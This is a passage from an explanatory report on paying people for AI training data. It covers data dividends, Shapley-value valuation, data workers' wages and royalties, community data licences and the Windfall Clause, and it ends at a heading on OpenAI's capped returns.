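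By 2026 the idea had reached an American election campaign. Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* that Talarico told a crowd "we want our royalty checks" for the use of "our collective intellectual property". A royalty normally goes to whoever made the work, but Talarico would give every American citizen a stake. McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to pay everyone, through public ownership of AI companies, and that his bill would pay an estimated $1,000 a person.

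### What an equal share of revenue would pay

If a company with annual revenue $R$ gives up a share $s$, and $N$ people divide it equally, each receives $sR/N$. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. The table applies a 10% share to that revenue and to two much larger ones.

| Annual revenue | 10% share | Each US resident (340 million) | Each person on Earth (8.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
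| $13 billion | $1.3 billion | $3.82 | $0.16 |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $29 | $1.22 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $294 | $12 |

Companies would need combined revenue of $3.4 trillion to match Alaska's recent $1,000 dividend. Alaska can pay that much because it divides the income from a very large fund among a small population. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the cost of sending each payment could use up much of the payment itself.

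An equal dividend does not reflect what each person supplied, so many supporters would prefer to pay people according to their contributions. Apart from the legal obstacle that Alaska's first dividend law met, such a scheme would have to measure those contributions before paying anyone.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Data valuation is the attempt to estimate how much particular data added to a model's performance. Suppose three writers supply a model's training data. A and B have written nearly the same thing, and C has written something different. The model earns $60 million if the developer trains it on the work of A, B or both, $30 million on C's work alone, and $100 million on C's work plus that of A, B or both.

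The leave-one-out method measures a writer's contribution by retraining the model without that writer's text and recording how much the developer's earnings fall. Without A, the developer still has B's text and earns $100 million, so A's contribution is zero. B's is zero for the same reason. Without C, earnings fall to $60 million, so C's contribution is $40 million. The method leaves the other $60 million unassigned, even though the developer would have lost $70 million if it had neither A's nor B's text.

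The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, corrects this. It is calculated as if the writers joined one at a time, and each receives what their arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 30 |
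| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Average | 31.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 |

The payments now add up to $100 million. In general, with $n$ contributors and $V(S)$ standing for the value of a model trained on the data of group $S$, contributor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to a group that does not yet include $i$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$.

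*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four conditions, and only this rule meets all of them: the payments add up to the whole value, equivalent contributors get equal amounts, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the values from separate tasks can be added together. The second condition applies however the contributors got their data, so the formula would pay B as much as A even if B had copied A's text.

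Shapley values also shrink when many people hold similar data. With $k$ near-duplicate writers in place of A and B, each receives

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(60 + \frac{10}{k+1}\right)$$

million dollars. One writer alone would get $65 million, and each of a thousand would get about $60,000. The thousand together still receive $60 million, because the model needs what they wrote. It just doesn't need any one of them. Most web pages are in this position, since thousands of others explain how to boil an egg.

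The example also leaves out the developer. If we add the developer as a fourth participant, without whom the model is worth nothing, the formula gives the developer $59.2 million, C $19.2 million, and A and B $10.8 million each. Someone has to decide who counts as a participant before the formula can divide the money, and that decision changes the payouts more than the choice of valuation method does.

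Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate the price of a whole dataset as the cost of paying people to write it again. They assume that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a novel costs $150 and a blog post $4. Even so, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, rewriting the training text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Three of the ten companies they examined would have owed more than their annual revenue.

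These figures show how much unpaid work went into the models, but not what that work is worth to a developer. Nobody would commission trillions of words at that price, and a developer that had to pay it would use less text, or more copyright-free text.

### Why nobody can calculate it exactly

An exact Shapley calculation requires a separate model for every possible combination of contributors, or $2^n$ models for $n$ contributors. Three writers would require eight models, and 300 would require more models than there are atoms in the observable universe. Leave-one-out requires far fewer, but it is still impractical. Dividing the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement this way would take one extra training run for each of the 482,460 books, which would cost $4.8 trillion at $10 million per run.

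Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou brought the Shapley value into machine learning in 2019 with a method called Data Shapley. They added data in a random sample of the possible orders instead of trying them all, and abandoned an order once more data stopped improving the model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses the same approach with 64 random orders and small stand-in models. This is practical for 100 data sources, which require at most 6,400 small training runs, but not for 100 million people, who could require up to 6.4 billion.

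Other methods avoid retraining. In-Run Data Shapley (2025) divides up the credit during a single training run. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) trains a second model to predict the Shapley values for each new question put to the original model, which would suit a scheme that paid contributors by the answer. Many of the other methods compare gradients, the adjustments that each piece of text makes to a model's internal numbers during training. A passage gets credit for an answer if it pushes the model in a direction that would improve that answer.

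### How well the estimates work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran such methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured speed and memory use at that size, but tested accuracy on three smaller models, with 124 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

To test estimates of how much each passage affected a model, researchers took models already trained on large collections of text and trained them further on 512 short passages. They then removed one passage, repeated this training and recorded how the model's errors changed, and did this for 50 passages. The changes were so small that the researchers had to switch off a source of randomness in training and use high-precision arithmetic to detect them. On the smallest model, the best estimates ranked the passages much as the retraining did, with a correlation of 0.845,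 where 1 would be perfect agreement.

That is a good result for a narrow question. The 512 passages together were shorter than most novels, and the test did not value any of the text the models had learned from earlier, which is the text a data dividend would have to value.

Attribution methods handle near-duplicates especially poorly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that changes one property of the training text at a time, and shows that redundant passages make the estimates worse. A dividend would most need reliable estimates for web text, which is full of reposts and quotations. BM25, a word-matching formula that search engines have used for decades, did better than gradient methods on some earlier benchmarks and worse on others, so a writer's payment could depend heavily on which method an administrator chose.

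The scores also depend on the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on general instructions to make it better at summarising conversations. At each step they discarded the lower-scoring half of the examples, and the model ended up better at the task than one trained on all of them. The scores are therefore useful to a developer choosing data. But a recipe that scores badly for summarising conversations might score well for answering questions about cooking, so if people were paid by score, their pay would depend on who chose the test.

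Outsiders cannot check any of this on commercial models. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution "still largely unsolved" and notes that it requires knowing the training data, which commercial services do not disclose.

### Who would gain from payment by contribution

Even if each person's contribution could be measured perfectly, payments based on it could be very unequal. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments on ten datasets with three kinds of simple model. Some of the dividends were much more unequal than incomes in the United States. In many cases, the median payment to one demographic group was less than 80% of the median payment to another. Chatbots are far more complex than these models, so the figures may not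 apply to them. But a small minority of users produces much of the content on Wikipedia and YouTube, and any scheme that pays by contribution will favour them.

Defenders of data dividends can say that royalties for songs and novels are just as unequal, and that people who contribute more should earn more. This is a reasonable defence of the payments as wages, but a poor one for a policy that its supporters advertise as a remedy for inequality.

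Paying for volume would be worse, because it would reward padding. A person with a chatbot can produce a thousand reviews in an afternoon. Shapley values are harder to inflate, since repetitive text adds little, but people can still manipulate them. If A opens a second account in the earlier example and posts the same text there, the formula assigns $20.8 million to each of the three near-duplicates. A's total rises by $10 million to $41.7 million, and B's falls from $31.7 million to $20.8 million.

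To stop this, the payer would have to know who is behind every account. Kandpal and Raffel note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of their author, and that a name alone would not be enough to direct a payment. A working system would link years of posts to a legal identity and a bank account. People who wrote under a pseudonym about an illness or an abusive partner would have to give up their anonymity to collect what might be a few dollars.

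### Paying groups and bargaining together

Many of these problems are smaller when the contributors are groups. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) treats whole data sources as the participants. With ten sources there are only 1,024 combinations to compare, and removing an entire source changes a model enough to measure. An encyclopedia's foundation or a programmers' forum could then receive the money and spend it on its members or its servers, without keeping a file on each person. But a few powerful members could capture the money, a risk that publishers' licence fees also carry.

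Groups can also bargain, which gives people a reason to organise even if nobody computes a Shapley value. The developer loses nothing if only A or only B withdraws, but it loses $70 million if both do, so together they could demand a large payment. This is the argument for a data union, which negotiates for its members and can threaten to withhold their data. A data cooperative or trust plays a similar role, with a legal duty to act in its members' interests.

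The threat of a walkout works only if nearly everyone with similar data joins the union. If a third writer with the same text stays out, the walkout by A and B has no effect. That writer could ask the developer for up to $70 million, so each member has a reason to leave the union and make a private deal. Freelancers who agree on a price may also break American competition law, since its exemption for trade unions generally covers only employees.

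Members must also be able to withdraw their data. In May 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, tried to delete or deface their answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI. The site restored answers and suspended accounts. Blocking crawlers is not reliable either. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignore requests not to crawl. Unions therefore have the best prospects where developers need a steady supply of new material and the union can cut it off, as the journalists at Le Monde could. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe existing data unions as early experiments.

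In *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (2026), Nicholas Vincent, who led the 2019 simulations, proposes putting the burden of proof on the companies. He presumes that a capable, profitable AI system owes much of its value to data that people produced in common. A government would tax a set share of the profits, perhaps 50%, and a company could lower its bill by documenting that it had licensed or otherwise fairly obtained the data behind its model's abilities. In his example, a company with $10 billion in profits above a normal return has a taxable base of $5 billion, which falls to $2.5 billion if the company can account for half of its data.

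This reverses the usual incentive, since a company that keeps its training data secret pays the most. Auditors would still have to judge how far each documented source contributed to the model's abilities, but for a few large datasets instead of millions of people. Vincent concedes that the 50% is a placeholder and that the scheme fails if companies capture the auditors. A company could also cut its tax by buying licences from publishers and platforms that pass nothing on to the people who wrote the material.

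Under Vincent's plan, the money would go into national funds or, ideally, a global one. Like the California group, he advises against valuing each person's contribution when making payments for past data. The simplest alternative is Raghavan and Schneier's equal split, under which nobody would have to trace individual posts and opening a second account would earn a person nothing extra.

Some contributors want credit for their work, which an equal payment cannot give them. Wührl and colleagues observe that blanket licences may be enough to meet some financial claims, but a writer who is trying to build a reputation needs readers to know whose work they are reading. A link to the work would help that writer in a way that a $29 cheque would not.

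## Pay and royalties for data workers and data-owning communities

A company can pay royalties to the data workers it hires without calculating Shapley values, because it already has their names, hours and bank details. The problem of tracing contributors, which defeats most data dividends, therefore hardly arises. Yet data workers nearly always receive one payment and own nothing afterwards.

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label passages describing violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT. A TIME investigation found that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*, the workers made about $1.32 to $2 an hour, which is 11% to 16% of the contract rate.

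Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover buildings, managers, quality checks and staff benefits. Without its accounts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap between that figure and workers' pay was profit. BigDATAwire quotes the company as saying it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage. For a 160-hour month, that comes to $1.31 to $2.02 an hour, so the two sides roughly agreed on the pay but disagreed about whether it was fair.

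Workers also said that productivity demands made the company's counselling hard to use. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early. ChatGPT came out that November, and the people who had labelled the passages had no claim on what it earned.

### Court cases in Kenya and the end of Sama

Sama began labelling data for Meta in 2017, and by 2019 its Nairobi office was also reviewing graphic posts from across Africa for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Tech-ish. The office's content moderators removed posts and did not train models, but their lawsuits are the main test of what outsourced workers can recover from a technology company. They also organised with data workers. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes the joint demands of people who had worked on Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT, 150 of whom voted in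 Nairobi that year to form a union.

Daniel Motaung, a former content moderator, accused Sama and Meta of human trafficking and unfair dismissal, and 184 other former moderators brought a separate case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024, which allowed the workers to pursue Meta, the wealthier company, as well as its subcontractor Sama.

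The employment court postponed its ruling on the 184 moderators again in February 2026. Claimants in the Kenyan cases are seeking more than $1.6 billion, according to HapaKenya (2026). Another 30 former moderators want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. There is no record of any damages being paid. The claims concern harm and dismissal, so even if the workers won in full, they would not get a share in the products they worked on.

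Governments that want outsourcing jobs have a reason to side with employers, and Kenya's may also change the law. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 tech workers have petitioned against a bill that they say Meta and Sama lobbied for after losing the appeal. According to the petition, the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

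Those jobs then disappeared anyway. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its data-labelling contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November, Sama told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama blamed lawsuits, but it has an interest in doing so because the alternative explanation is that it had lost a major customer. Either way, anyone who wins a judgment against Sama will have to compete with its other creditors. Meta can still pay, and moderators were pressing it over their mental health a week after the news about Sama (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

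### Specialists at $85 an hour

As models improved, developers began to need doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its 30,000 or so contractors $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour, which is over 40 times the best rate on the OpenAI project in Nairobi. But at that rate $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work, an average of 35 minutes a day per contractor. Some contractors must work far more than this and others not at all, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to anyone's income.

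Pay can also fall suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor closed a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Two months earlier, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI products. GlobalLogic's own raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those it hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Contractors for Scale AI and its rival Surge AI have sued in California, claiming that the firms wrongly classed them as self-employed to avoid paying what employees are owed.

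### Karya's royalties on resale

Karya, a nonprofit that started in Bengaluru in 2021, collects speech and text in Indian languages and sells the data to technology companies, universities and charities. When a TIME reporter visited in 2023, it was paying at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus for accurate recordings. Chandrika, a teacher, made $31.30 by reading Kannada aloud for about six hours, roughly what she has left from a month's school pay after bus fares.

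Karya also promises to pay its workers again when it resells data they helped produce. Storyboard18's *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* gives the example of a Marathi dataset that Karya builds for Microsoft and later sells to Google. The contributors receive all the revenue from the second sale, divided according to the hours they worked.

By mid-2023 Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 people and nearly $800,000 in wages to about 30,000. Royalties averaged about $29 per recipient, slightly more than the average worker's $27 in wages. None of the villagers a reporter met had received royalties, because they had only just started the work.

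Speakers earn a royalty only when their data is sold again, so Microsoft could use the Marathi recordings in ten products without owing them anything more. Datasets that Karya gives away earn no royalties either. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to its Project Vaani, one of the largest collections of Indian dialects, and the plan is to release the data openly. That will help anyone who wants to build speech tools for a neglected dialect, but the contributors will not earn royalties from it.

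Karya makes the sales itself, so its accounts should show what it owes, though workers have no independent way to check them. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports total wages of more than $3.2 million for about 134,000 workers. That averages about $24 a worker, roughly the same as in 2023, although some people who signed up may never have done a task. A few have earned much more, including a data validator in Arunachal Pradesh who made $3,000. The report gives no figure for royalties, so the 2023 sum is the latest on record.

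Karya reports that 81% of its revenue from data contracts in the last fiscal year went to workers as wages. Sama's labellers got less than a fifth of the price OpenAI paid, but this comparison makes Karya look better than it should, because in 2023 donors were covering the salaries of all 24 of its full-time staff. Sama also began as an anti-poverty nonprofit and later became an ordinary business. It would be harder for Karya to make the same change, because its commercial arm must by law donate its profits to the nonprofit. The founders therefore have little to gain from cutting wages.

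### Basecamp Research's payments for gene samples

Basecamp Research, a London company, gathers microbes from around the world and uses their genes to train AI models that design proteins for medicine and industry. It gets consent and agrees terms before sampling, as the Nagoya Protocol requires, and its contracts also cover the genetic sequence data.

Basecamp Research has described what triggers a royalty in different ways. *Collaborate with us under the Nagoya Protocol* offers royalties from "successful commercialisation". In its agreement with Cameroon, the company promised to pay whenever its models used Cameroonian sequences to design proteins for healthcare or cleaner industry (Basecamp Research, 2024). The Cameroonian terms are much better for the provider, because most designs never become products. Cameroon's scientists were also due to get training, a molecular laboratory and research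 funding.

Basecamp says it has paid royalties to 60 organisations in 21 countries since 2023 (Goldman 2026, *Could data from 100 million species help cure disease?*), up from 37 recipients in 13 countries in August 2024. It has not published the total amount paid in either case. AOL's *Who wins from nature's genetic bounty?* reports one payment of £250 to the nature project that runs a former quarry at Ribblehead in Yorkshire. Sixty payments of that size would total £15,000, but the true total may be much higher, and the Ribblehead payment should grow if the product develops.

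Basecamp labels each sample when it collects it, so it can trace a sequence to its source, which nobody can do with most web text. It then estimates how much each sample contributed to a result. But Basecamp itself calculates what it owes, and no outside audit is on record. To check the calculation, providers would need a contractual right to inspect its records and the expertise to question its method.

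Basecamp has two commercial reasons to keep paying. It advertises to drug companies that it can trace every sequence to a permit, which protects them from legal disputes. It also needs permission for more sampling, since its latest project aims to cover more than 100 million species at thousands of sites. But the royalties cannot rise very far, because customers could switch to free public databases. The royalties also come out of Basecamp's own revenue, so if a customer's drug earns billions, the communities will benefit only as far as Basecamp has negotiated a share for itself.

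### Licences written for language communities

An open licence lets anyone use a dataset for free, but large companies have the computers and engineers to profit from it first. Okorie and Omino, two legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence to correct this. Users in Africa and other developing countries may copy and adapt the data if they credit the source and share their versions on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's owners ask for, such as money, computing power or training.

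If a company must provide the benefit before it uses the data, the community does not have to track the company's sales for years, as it would with a royalty. But the two sides must then set the price before anyone knows what the data is worth, which is also a weakness of many Nagoya contracts.

According to *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski 2026), the licence covered only one dataset as of April 2026. The dataset contains recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers, and the people who made it chose the licence in workshops. There is no record of a wealthy user paying or providing any other benefit. Tarkowski supports the experiment, and the Mozilla Foundation, which commissioned his report, also backed the licence's development, so his doubts carry some weight. He questions whether a community could act against a company that broke the terms,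 since nobody has the power to inspect a developer's training data. He also points out that the licence treats Chinese companies as users from a developing country, although some of them are among the largest in AI.

Lelapa AI, an African research lab, responded to this kind of problem with a variant called the Esethu licence, which sets different terms for Africa and the rest of the world. But a company can get around any such division by working through a subsidiary or a university on the favoured side.

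Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, keeps tighter control over the data it holds. In 2018 it gathered more than 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in ten days and used it to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's guardian and benefits are meant to go back to the community. Outsiders have to ask to use the data, and Te Hiku decides whether their project serves Māori. It is easier to tell who speaks for the community here than it was for rooibos, because the speakers gave their recordings directly to Te Hiku.

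Te Hiku's permission triggers any benefit under this licence, and no royalty is on record. Te Hiku has treated control as more important than income, and turned down an American data company that offered to pay for Māori recordings. It can monitor its own archive but not the rest of the internet. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of audio it classed as Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in 2018. Guardianship therefore protects the recordings a community holds, but it cannot stop companies from training models on recordings of its language from elsewhere.

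### A public trust for training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public body that would bargain with commercial developers over data from across the internet. The body would collect web data and the feedback that data workers produce, and license both to the developers. Its trustees would have a legal duty to act for the public and would report to the legislature.

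The trust would have four jobs:

1. Collect training data by copying the web and taking charge of the country's user data.
2. Check that developers who sign up train only on data from the trust.
3. Persuade or oblige developers to use the trust instead of collecting their own.
4. Negotiate terms, including safety audits and a percentage of the revenue from each model.

The royalties would go into public funds. Part of the revenue from an image generator, for example, could pay for grants to artists, much as Canada's levy on blank cassettes and CDs supported musicians. Chan and colleagues prefer a royalty to a tax on windfall profits because a royalty could begin immediately. A 2% royalty on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have raised about $260 million.

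The proposal depends on the third job. A developer that can copy the web has no reason to pay a trust for the same pages, and American judges have so far given such copying some legal protection. A government would have to make the trust compulsory or offer something developers cannot get elsewhere, such as access to public records. Chan and colleagues also discuss the risk that developers will turn to AI-generated text and feedback, which would weaken the trust's bargaining power. No country has created such a trust.

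It also would not solve the problem of the workers in Nairobi. Chan and colleagues want the trust to be in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain, and the royalties to go into national funds, so if the trust were American, the work of a Kenyan who graded a model's answers would help pay for grants to American artists.

### A fair wage or a lasting stake

Defenders of the ordinary wage argue that developers owe data workers nothing more, because the developer carries the risk. A labeller at Sama would have earned the same if ChatGPT had failed. A wage is also easier to enforce than a royalty, because it is due within weeks, while the employer still needs the work.

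This argument holds only if the wage is fair. Manu Chopra, Karya's chief executive, told TIME that the industry's wages are "a failure of the market". He recalled image labellers in Mumbai who made about $0.40 an hour producing data that sold for at least ten times as much. Higher pay would address this complaint even if workers received no stake.

The stronger case for a stake is that some data keeps producing value long after the work ends. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour, and the workers would have taken home at most $32,000 for those hours. One hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is $130,000, so even a tiny share would have paid them several times their wages every year, though thousands of other groups could claim a share too. AI companies already apply this principle to their own engineers, who receive shares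 as well as salaries.

Recordings of Kannada will be useful for as long as people speak the language, but a rating of one model's answers may lose most of its value when the next model replaces it. The case for royalties is therefore stronger for Karya's speech data than for much of the grading that Mercor sells.

Royalties become risky when workers have to give up wages to get them. Suppose a worker gives up $d$ today for a royalty of $R$ that has a probability $p$ of arriving, after $t$ years. If she owes money at a yearly interest rate $i$, the trade pays off on average only when

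$$pR \ge d\,(1+i)^t.$$

At 36% interest, a worker who gives up $10 now needs an expected royalty of $25 three years later to break even. By mid-2023, about 13% of Karya's workers had received a royalty, and the average was $29. At those odds, the royalty would have to be nearly $190. The odds should improve as Karya resells older datasets, but several of the villagers TIME met were struggling with medical debts and needed the money immediately, unlike a well-paid engineer who can wait for her shares to rise.

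Karya pays royalties on top of its $5 minimum, so its workers don't have to accept lower wages in exchange for them. An ordinary company that owed royalties would probably try to recover them by offering lower wages, unless a law or a union contract set a minimum. Hollywood actors have both a minimum rate and residuals, which are payments for repeat showings of a film. Their union can strike, and anyone can see when a film is on television. A labeller in Nairobi has less bargaining power because she competes with labellers in Manila, and she usually cannot find out which models used her work.

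The company that owes the royalty would also need to be in business when payment is due. If Sama had promised its workers a share of future earnings, they would now be creditors of a company in liquidation. The developer would therefore have to owe the money directly, but Meta spent years arguing that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it.

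## The Windfall Clause and OpenAI's abandoned profit cap

Data workers' royalties would be safest if the AI developer itself owed them. A few people in and around AI companies have considered a much larger promise, to give away part of a developer's profits if AI makes it extraordinarily rich. The Windfall Clause is a model contract for such a promise, and no AI company is known to have signed one. OpenAI made its own version in 2019 by capping investors' returns and assigning the excess to a nonprofit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

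### How the Windfall Clause would work

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed it in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. A company would sign the clause while enormous profits were still unlikely. It would owe money only in years when its pre-tax profit was very large relative to world output, and the rate would rise in brackets, as income tax does.

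| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Part of that slice given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the remaining $800 billion. In billions of dollars, that is

$$0.01 \times 1{,}080 + 0.20 \times 800 = 170.8,$$

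or about 8.5% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. They included the 1% bracket partly for legal reasons, because a company that has already made small payments will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach that bracket, but Apple has since reached it too. Apple's pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in fiscal 2025 was slightly more than 0.1% of world output, so it would have owed around $150 million if it had signed the clause.

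### Why directors could sign

Company directors must act in the company's interest, and shareholders might sue over a gift of $170 billion. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts allow charitable gifts of a "reasonable" size. To decide what is reasonable, judges look to the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of a year's taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the courts approved a settlement that included a museum donation, which the two sides valued at anywhere from 7% to 17% of the company's income.

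O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the Clause by its expected cost on the day of signing. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion every year from then on. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that obligation has an expected cost of $649 million today, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were worth little at the time and more than $5 billion when he exercised them. Shareholders would have only about three years from the signing to challenge the Clause.

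This argument weakens as a company gets closer to a windfall. By the same method, a company with a 10% chance of owing those payments starting in five years would be giving away $288 billion, which its board could hardly defend as ordinary philanthropy. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and warned that "the clock is ticking".

*The Windfall Clause* also lists reasons why a company might want to sign. The company would gain goodwill at once but might never have to pay. Signing could also help with recruitment, and the paper cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to seize or heavily tax a company that had promised to share. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière, which had made huge profits on uranium for the atomic bomb, tried something similar. Fearing nationalisation,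 it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

No company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause in six years, which suggests that companies value these benefits less than O'Keefe and colleagues hoped. OpenAI, at least, is unlikely to have been unaware of the proposal, because it helped to fund the research and O'Keefe's contact address is an OpenAI email address.

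Signing could also put a company at a disadvantage if investors prefer rivals that keep all their profits. But in the game-theory model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms racing to build powerful AI often gain by joining, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if two rivals would split the prize equally, neither has a reason to release an unsafe system early just to be first. It cites the Windfall Clause as a way to achieve this. But the Clause pays humanity at large and gives the losing company nothing, so the result supports a profit-sharing pact between rivals instead.

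### Ways out of the contract

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that a developer about to earn a windfall would usually do better to break the contract, because a court might order it to pay less than it had promised, or nothing. The developer could also break the contract early, for example by licensing its unfinished technology to a company that never signed. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could have expected as reasonably likely. A judge who put the chance of a $488 billion payment at 1% would award about $5 billion for that year's payment, and a judge who considered the payment remote speculation would award nothing. A court also won't make the developer break its agreement with a buyer who acted in good faith.

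O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it. Selling for less than the technology was worth would breach the directors' duty to shareholders. This is a good answer when the company sells its technology, but shareholders could sell their shares instead. The money would then go to them, not the company, and the new owner could build the next system in a subsidiary that had not signed the clause. To prevent this, the contract would have to require any buyer of the company to sign too.

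Moving profit between existing subsidiaries is easier to prevent, because the Clause can apply to the profits of the whole group. Accounting is harder to control, because a developer that spends all its revenue on research and computing can report no profit for years while its share price rises sharply. Basing payments on the company's market value would solve that problem, but the company might owe money in a year when it made a loss.

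Payment in shares would be harder to escape. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* recommends it because English courts treat some shares as unique and are therefore more likely to order a company to hand them over than to award damages. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest bonds that convert into shares once the company earns a windfall. They say the company could still attract investors by selling them new shares with a stronger claim to the profits. That would ease the competitive disadvantage, but each sale would leave less for the public.

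The company and the distributor, the body that receives and spends the money, could also later agree to change their contract. The company could offer a smaller but certain payment in place of the larger, uncertain one. The distributor might have good reasons to accept, and the public would have no vote unless the contract gave it one.

### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. One is a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, which would employ experts to choose the most effective projects. To prevent elite capture, several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An outside party would also have a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is necessary because usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of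 an American charity, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. The $488 billion payment, divided among 10 billion people, would come to about $49 each a year. An AI for Good Fund would pay research teams to apply AI to health, the environment and other UN development goals.

The experts would probably do more good per dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues cite evidence that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, achieve more than cash. The trust would be easier to understand and defend. They leave the choice open, and also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign.

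### Asking governments instead

Recent proposals rely more on governments than on voluntary commitments by companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) analyses a plan by Larsen and colleagues to make companies buy permits before building computing capacity or robots, and to pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The charge would be harder to evade than a tax on profits because companies would pay it before they had any profits to hide, but it would leave ownership of the machines as concentrated as before.

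The Windfall Trust, an organisation that shares its name with one of the three distributors, wants to build a global safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. In 2026 it was mainly advising governments, and according to its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, few policymakers are developing specific responses. The companies have also turned to public policy. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes a three-stage plan from Anthropic. Governments would start with wage insurance and capital accounts, expand unemployment insurance if job losses reached recession levels, and introduce something like a basic income only if unemployment became unprecedented. The plan doesn't commit any of Anthropic's own profits.

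### OpenAI's capped returns

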